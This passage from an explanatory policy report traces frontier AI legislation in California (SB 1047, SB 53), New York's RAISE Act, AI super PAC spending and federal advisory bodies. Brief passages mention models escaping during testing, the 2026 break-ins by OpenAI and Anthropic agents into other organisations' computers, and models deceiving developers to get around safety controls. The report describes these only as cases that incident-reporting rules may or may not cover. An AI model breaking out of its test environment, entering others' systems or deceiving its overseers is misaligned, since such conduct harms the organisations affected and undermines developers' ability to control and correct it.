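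A fine would depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a legal question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The panel could press the issue with a qualified alert, but the Commission's account of its November meeting mentions none.

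## Why did California reject one frontier AI bill and pass another?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, exactly a year later. In between, academics he had chosen published a report on governing frontier models. The academics wrote no legal text, so they had less power than the experts who drafted Europe's Code of Practice. Their report helped legislators justify new duties to disclose risks and report accidents, but to satisfy the bill's opponents, legislators still dropped a plan for outside audits.

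### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. The computing threshold was ten times the European Union's.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, also describes the vetoed one. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against cyberattacks and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and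 a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules.

The attorney general could have sought penalties from a developer whose model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

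Wiener softened the bill before it reached Newsom. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributes the changes to talks with companies, academics and developers of open-source models, which others can download and modify. Calvin was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener gave up a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill. A few changes made the bill stricter, such as requiring developers to publish their safety plans and setting binding rules for auditors.

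### Scientists on both sides

In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues told Newsom and legislative leaders that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They noted that developers would not need a licence or an agency's permission to train a model.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", published an article opposing the bill because she feared it would hurt open-source developers and university researchers. In *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied that he respected Li's scientific work but saw the bill as a "light touch" first step. The dispute was partly technical, since Bengio expected severe risks from the next generation of models. Scientists who agreed about the danger could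 still disagree about how much open research to give up to reduce it.

The sponsors of SB 1047 counted more than 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of frontier AI companies among its supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Unions and Hollywood artists also backed it. The sponsors did not count opponents, so their list cannot show what most AI scientists thought. Surveys of researchers are better evidence of that.

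The supporters' connections also became an issue. Fortune (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, a prominent supporter, advised Elon Musk's xAI and ran the Center for AI Safety. The centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, publicly mocked the movement's role in the campaign. According to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*, Wiener, by contrast, said the bill began as a "grassroots effort" with help from San Francisco's "hacker houses".

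OpenAI opposed the bill, telling Wiener in a letter that it wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law but that getting one would be "an uphill fight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, was among the Democrats who resisted it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* attributes their resistance to fear of offending large technology companies but gives no evidence for this.

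None of this stopped the legislature. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that states should leave AI safety to the federal government.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI's abilities were developing.

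Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention lobbying, but he probably would not have done so even if he had yielded to it. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

### The experts Newsom chose

Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill he vetoed; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They were asked to help California develop "workable guardrails" from a scientific analysis of the models and their risks, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

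Newsom could have tilted the result by choosing Li and none of the bill's best-known scientific supporters. The wider group was more balanced. Its lead writers were Scott Singer of Carnegie and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also helped draft the European Code. Deborah Raji, one of the few researchers at the Senate's 2023 forum, was among 13 other contributors. The group sent a draft to 24 outside reviewers, including Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting SB 1047. No author or reviewer is listed as affiliated with an AI company, though an academic affiliation does not reveal investments or consulting work.

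The leaders also published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. Independent researchers therefore had a much larger share of the comments than of senior officials' meetings in Brussels. But the group summarised the comments without saying who made them, so readers usually cannot trace a change in the report to a particular company or scientist.

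### What the report recommended

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and took no position on any bill. They accepted Newsom's demand for evidence but defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. They also reported that evidence of AI's potential to help novices build weapons or to escape human control had grown in the three months since their draft.

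Bommasani and colleagues took "trust but verify" as their motto. They argued that developers know most about their models, so the law should make them publish what they know. In an earlier index, 14 developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about safeguards. But a developer can disclose only what it has found, so the report called outside assessment "essential". Outsiders are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they have less reason to please it. Many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who test for safety flaws, and the report favoured legal protection for such work.

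It also made these suggestions:

- Whistleblower laws could protect employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, while users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable incidents should start short, so that important reports do not get lost.
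- Computing power works best as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve attention. Ordinary measures of company size are a poor guide, because a small company can build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek had shown.

Politicians could interpret these principles in many ways. A legislator could cite the passage on outside assessment to support either compulsory yearly audits or just protections for researchers who volunteer to test models.

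### How each provision changed

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on SB 1047, the European AI Act and the working group's report. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 16 July 2025, includes the amendments that the committee had agreed with Wiener, as does the July column in the table.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Experts' report, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
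|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Required | Outside assessment "essential" | Yearly from 2030 | None required |
| Whistleblowers | Could report violations to the state | Consider covering danger as well as lawbreaking | Employees and contractors protected | Only employees who handle safety risks protected |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same deadlines, but fewer incidents count |
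| Transparency | Publish safety plans and audit reports | Publish risks, safeguards and test results | Publish plans and risk assessments, including for internal use | Publish plans and summaries; internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Liability for harm | Penalties if a model caused or threatened serious harm | Not among its principles | No new liability | No new liability |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Not among its principles | Developer must say whether it can | No specific duty |
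| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Not among its principles | $10 million for the worst repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 was a much weaker bill than SB 1047 from the start. Wiener left out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the penalties for harm. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety plan, decides what level of risk would require action, and publishes the plan. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its plan, but the state cannot order a stricter one, so the law relies on critics, customers and journalists to notice when a plan is lax.

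The report had its clearest influence in July. The version of SB 53 before the committee did not require audits, and the committee's staff quoted the report at length to argue that it should. They compared companies that assess themselves with students who grade their own exams. Few firms yet had the skills to audit an AI developer, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give firms time to develop them.

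The committee followed the report less closely on company size. It cited the experts' doubts about relying on computing power, then exempted companies with yearly revenue of $100 million or less, a figure from a proposal by Anthropic. But the experts had also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size.

### What opponents won in September

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September 2025. Six days later, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts and said they were made "to address opposition concerns". This shows industry influence more directly than most of the evidence on the European Code, where campaigners had to infer motives from matching texts. The committee did not say which opponent had asked for each cut.

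The final bill dropped the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors, a group that can include the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. It also no longer let the attorney general update which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

SB 53 now requires developers to report some kinds of incident only if they cause death or physical injury. The July version would have required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Under the final version, a developer doesn't have to report a theft, even by a foreign spy, unless it leads to death or injury. Signatories of the European Code, by contrast, must report serious cybersecurity breaches. SB 53 still requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get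 around safety controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Two of the September changes were less one-sided than the committee's list suggests. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, so a developer earning $300 million would no longer have to publish a full safety plan. But the new text imposed lighter duties on every developer that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue. A company earning $50 million, exempt in July, would now have to report incidents and publish basic information about its models.

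The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but careless developers could face larger fines under the final law than under the July version of the bill. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had repeatedly and knowingly broken the law in a way that endangered life or risked catastrophe. A minor, unknowing violation, such as publishing a document late, carried a maximum of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The final law has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a paperwork error might cost $1 million and unsuccessfully asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

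### Who welcomed SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill, SB 53. In its letter to legislators, the company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other frontier developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. The bill puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, whereas Stigler would have expected an established company to favour a rule that burdened newcomers. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step".

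Scientists who had disagreed over SB 1047 moved closer together on SB 53. Russell urged Newsom to sign it, complaining that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law "moves us towards" their principles (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). SB 53's disclosure rules threatened open-source developers less than SB 1047's shutdown requirement had, and they appealed to people who still disagreed about how large the risks were.

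### Experts, industry or the governor?

The experts' work mattered most for persuading Newsom, or for giving him a reason to change course. He had asked for a scientific basis, they supplied one, and he signed a bill that drew on it, SB 53. Legislators quoted the experts on nearly every part of that bill, but the legislature had already passed a stronger one without their report, and it included safety plans, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

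Newsom's record partly supports the more cynical view that he used the experts to justify a compromise. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it didn't cover smaller models that might be dangerous. SB 53 doesn't cover them either, since it has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts companies with lower revenue from the main duties. He could reply that a disclosure law is less likely to create false confidence because people would expect less protection from it. Still, if size had been the decisive problem, he would have had reason to reject SB 53 as well. His administration also helped shape the text, since Wiener thanked it for "working with us to refine the legislation".

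The report only partly suited Newsom. Bommasani and colleagues found growing evidence of severe risks and insisted on outside assessment, which made it harder for him to do nothing. By taking no position on any bill, they acted much as Pielke's honest brokers should, but this also made their report easy to use selectively. Anthropic cited it in favour of SB 53, while the trade groups cited its warning about company size against the same bill.

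The audits are the best test of who had more power, because the experts' advice conflicted with what opponents wanted. In July the committee explained why the public needed audits, and in September it recorded their removal as a concession to opponents. This meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, but meeting all of it would require evidence of who demanded the cut. The shortage of qualified auditors was a fair objection to starting at once, but the delay until 2030 had already dealt with it. Even if this was capture, it would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because Californians are probably better off with SB 53 than with no law.

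Industry therefore had more influence than the experts over how strict SB 53 became. Newsom had more than either, because his veto had already persuaded Wiener to abandon most of SB 1047.

### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first official evidence of how it is working should come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report annually on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will combine the cases and leave out names, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but not which developers were responsible.

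The September cuts could affect whether developers must report incidents like the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report a loss of control that damaged someone else's property, including intangible property. The signed law requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into another organisation's computers would normally cause neither, so developers would probably not have to tell the state about such an incident unless it met one of the law's other tests.

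New York later borrowed from SB 53, but other states continued to debate audits after California dropped them. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would combine published safety plans with yearly outside audits, much as the July version of SB 53 had.

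## What did lobbying and campaign money change in New York?

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill that was stricter than the one California signed that September. In December Governor Kathy Hochul got the sponsors to accept a text based on California's. Technology companies had asked for something similar, but the evidence that their money or lobbying influenced Hochul is circumstantial. AI donors' spending on the 2026 elections is easier to count, and it seems to have had little effect. Rival groups spent about $27 million on the congressional race of Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, who lost to a candidate who promised to pursue the same AI policies.

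### The bill that legislators passed

Two Democrats, State Assembly member Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for training, with some exceptions for academic work. Developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban much like the one in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

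Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, and 73 supported it, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026). The supporters included independent AI experts and even some start-ups and venture capital firms.

The opponents were mostly business groups. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors that includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that New York's bills went much further. Aleph Alpha had similarly argued in Germany for regulating uses instead of models. In a joint letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, trade groups favored industry best practices, safety research and existing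 laws against misuse.

### Hochul's replacement text

A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill. She can also send the sponsors edits and sign the bill on condition that they pass them as an amendment in the new year. The public does not see the details during the negotiations. Opponents of the RAISE Act therefore had about six months after the legislature's vote when they needed to persuade only the governor.

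In December Hochul crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Issie Lapowsky first reported this on the AI news site Transformer, citing two people who had read the edits. One described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors did win some changes, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. On 8 January 2026 Bores and Gounardes introduced the amendment they had negotiated with her.

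| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Agreed amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
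| What developers must report | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly incidents that have caused harm | Mostly incidents that have caused harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also got tougher wording on safety plans. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while Hochul's draft would have required them only to describe how they approach risks, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

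Their largest gain was probably a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will pay for it through fees, and it can enforce the law, issue regulations and publish a yearly report, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). California's officials have narrower powers. Without the office, New York's law would have done little, because the large developers already had to meet the same requirements in California. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first proposal and a veto.

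### A faster deadline for fewer reports

The 72-hour deadline is an improvement on California's 15 days, as Bores and Gounardes said, but San Francisco Public Press found that a changed definition had undone much of the benefit. The original bill required developers to report a "safety incident", which included events that only raised the risk of harm. The amendment uses California's narrower term, "critical safety incident", which mostly covers events that have already hurt someone.

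Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March, the developer notices that day, and on 1 September someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people. Under the original bill, the developer would have had to tell the state by 4 March. Under the amendment, the 72 hours would normally start in September. The sponsors got a deadline 12 days shorter than California's, but in this case the new definition would delay the report by six months.

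A developer must still give early warning of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The developer therefore has to judge the scale of a disaster before it happens. The sponsors also point out that a developer must report an incident if it reasonably believes one has occurred. This helps when the facts are unclear, but it doesn't widen the list of incidents that must be reported.

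Gounardes had written the clause on stolen weights to close California's loophole. He told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". The amendment also moved the law's start date to January 2027, too late to cover the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026.

### Fundraisers, advertisements and universities

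Both sides raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election. In October 2025 Bores co-hosted an event, attended by AI experts and software engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign. Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, and Julie Samuels, the president of the trade group Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Sources told David Dayen, the executive editor of the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, that she had delayed acting on the bill so she could collect donations from both sides. Her spokeswoman told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

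The American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. It warned in advertisements and text messages that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs. Gounardes joked that the messages made it sound as if the bill would leave children without ice cream. The bill's supporters also campaigned. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, helped organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents.

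Universities joined the campaign through the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI. In a June letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) said it represented academic experts as well as developers and nonprofits. It argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for later uses they cannot control and would effectively block the release of the most powerful open models, much as Li had feared in California.

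From 23 November, the coalition ran advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The coalition's members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that none of the universities it asked would say whether they had known about the advertisements. Their membership therefore doesn't show that their AI scientists opposed the bill, but it gave a campaign about jobs the authority of institutions that employ many AI scientists.

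### More than the local lobby wanted

Hochul does not appear to have simply followed the local technology lobby. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, but Hochul struck out that language with the rest. The sources were unhappy with the governor's text and Tech:NYC declined to comment, so their account needs some caution. Dayen notes that a Tech:NYC representative had publicly asked for the bill to look more like California's. Both accounts could be true, since the group may have wanted a text closer to California's SB 53 without wanting all of it.

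Other companies may have wanted all of Hochul's proposed changes. AI companies and start-ups had been suggesting that the bill follow California's more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. A developer that operates in both states saves effort if the rules match. Hochul may have wanted matching rules herself, particularly since President Trump was preparing an executive order against differing state laws. She may also have opened with an extreme offer so that she had something to concede.

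The amended law moved a long way towards what the industry wanted, and Gounardes says he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift in policy, a deliberate effort by the industry, and evidence that the effort caused the shift. The first two are present here, but the third is missing, since a governor worried about jobs or a clash with Washington might have chosen the same text.

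### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC started in August 2025, wants one national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. It works with affiliated super PACs for Democrats, Republicans and supporters of data centres. The network raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Of that, $75 million came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

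The group said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). That total includes money raised by nonprofits such as Build American AI, which don't have to name their donors.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards, supports a rival group of super PACs. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, WYSU (2026) reported. The nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money only on public education about AI, not on elections. But because that money covers educational work, the group can put more of its other money into campaigns. It sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed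 Bores, according to official filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Some of the donors were technical experts. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists four members of Anthropic's technical staff who each gave $250,000 or more, including Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million. The contest between the networks was therefore partly between groups of wealthy people in the AI industry, and scientists' opinions counted for more in it if they could make large donations.

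### The Bores primary

In October 2025 Bores announced that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had worked at several technology companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, and entered the Assembly in 2023, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, said in The American Prospect that he understood the technology and could use that knowledge to write rules. He had more direct experience of the industry than most legislators, but it didn't help him keep the ban on dangerous models, because Hochul could veto the bill.

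Leading the Future chose Bores as its main target and ran its first attack ad in December, the same week as Hochul's edits. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports that by the vote on 23 June 2026, groups that favour AI safety rules had spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. One of the groups supporting him, funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

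Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech he told both sets of AI donors that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Nathan Calvin, now the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning a seat. Attention from the attacks may explain part of that rise, but the $19 million his supporters spent may also have contributed.

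Campaign money made little difference to how the district's representative is likely to vote on AI, whichever side's spending worked better. If Leading the Future was responsible for Bores's defeat, it removed a particularly well-informed advocate of regulation, but the candidate who beat him also advocates it. By July, Leading the Future was supporting the amended RAISE Act while still objecting to Bores over the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

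### What happened in November

Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million of that across 50 races. Public First's super PACs had spent at least $23.3 million before election day, more than half of it on Bores.

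Most of this money went into primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The table combines results and spending from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). For some candidates, the networks spent the money shown in the table during the primary.

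| Race | Network's choice | Spending | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
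| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by more than four points. Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

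Graham might have lost by more without the spending, so these defeats don't prove that it had no effect. Democrats also did far better nationally than almost anyone had predicted, which hurt the Republicans both networks backed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests and ballot measures.

### Why a high win rate proves little

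By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. A group can achieve a record like this by backing people who were going to win anyway, and its first three winners, in March, were running for safe Republican seats.

A hypothetical group backs 100 candidates: 80 strong favourites, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, and 20 in close races, each with a 50 percent chance. If the group's money has no effect, it should expect 76 wins among the favourites and 10 in the close races, a win rate of 86 percent. If its money raises each candidate's chance in the close races to 60 percent, which would be a large effect, it should expect 88 wins, so it gains two seats but its win rate barely changes.

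A second group spends the same amount on each of 100 even contests, with the same effect on each. It wins only 60 percent of them, but that is ten more seats than it could expect without the spending. It has had five times the first group's influence, despite a much lower win rate.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A fair coin tossed 18 times would land heads at least ten times about 41 percent of the time. Fairshake's record looks worse when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates.

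### Whether the threat is enough

A super PAC can influence a law without winning an election if legislators change their behaviour to avoid becoming its next target. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that signed the joint letter against the RAISE Act. Public First Action tries to send the opposite signal. Its co-founder Brad Carson promised that no official who backs safeguards would "stand alone".

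Hochul is the politician most likely to have given way. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC "scared her". The first attack ad ran more than six months before the primary, when few voters would have been paying attention but Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. But her edits appeared in the same week, so she had probably settled on her approach before the ad ran. If the super PAC did scare her, it must have been through Leading the Future's earlier threats against Bores, which were public by November. The source was guessing and disliked the result, so the remark is weak evidence that those threats frightened her.

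Other politicians have not backed down. Lasher did not change his position after seeing what happened to Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a seat in the state senate. Members of Congress disagree about how much voters care. Representative Marc Veasey of Texas said in Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) that candidates like to campaign against such groups, but he doubts that doing so moves many people.

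Legislators who never introduced a bill because they expected an attack are harder to identify. They leave no amendments or election results to study, and they have little reason to admit it. The November results probably made the threat less convincing, since White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress depended on fear of its super PACs. But a legislator in a close primary may still not want to risk facing $8 million in opposition spending.

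## Who shapes federal AI policy in the United States?

President Trump's administration made the main federal decisions on frontier AI in 2026 without a new law. Technology leaders delayed and scaled back one of them, but the administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of others. Scientists and engineers had a more visible influence in Congress, on bills that have not passed.

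### Who was in the room in 2023 and 2024

Between September and December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums, private sessions to teach senators about AI. The four senators wrote in their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that they had heard from more than 150 experts.

Company founders and chief executives, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, dominated the first forum. The Daily Beast's count of three seats for researchers, ethicists and advocates is a little low, because the heads of a trade union federation and a civil rights coalition also attended. Later sessions were more mixed. The second, on innovation, included university scientists such as Max Tegmark of MIT and investors such as Marc Andreessen. The forums led to the roadmap but not to a law on frontier models.

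In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board that would advise it on protecting essential services such as power and transport.

| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft |
| Other companies | 3 | The heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum |
| Universities, think tanks and civil society | 6 | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
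| Government | 3 | The White House science adviser and the governor of Maryland |

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board included ten AI companies but no utilities, which would have to keep the power on during an AI-assisted attack. The group was more worried that nobody in the federal government could forbid the release of an unsafe model, whatever the board advised. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

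### A council of executives and an office of testers

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises on all areas of science policy. Trump named the first 13 members of his new council in March 2026, and almost all ran or invested in technology companies. They included Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen, who also gives money to the super PAC Leading the Future. The main exception was the physicist John Martinis. Several of the executives trained as engineers, so the council has technical knowledge, but many of its members stand to gain or lose money from AI rules.

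The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office with its own staff, tests AI models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and other developers had joined by May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that is wary of government vetting. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

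The council can advise and CAISI can test, but neither can decide whether a company may release a model. Other officials made that decision in the summer of 2026.

### The June executive order

That spring the White House prepared an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. It invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order in the Oval Office, then cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly derailed it. Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, co-chaired the science council.

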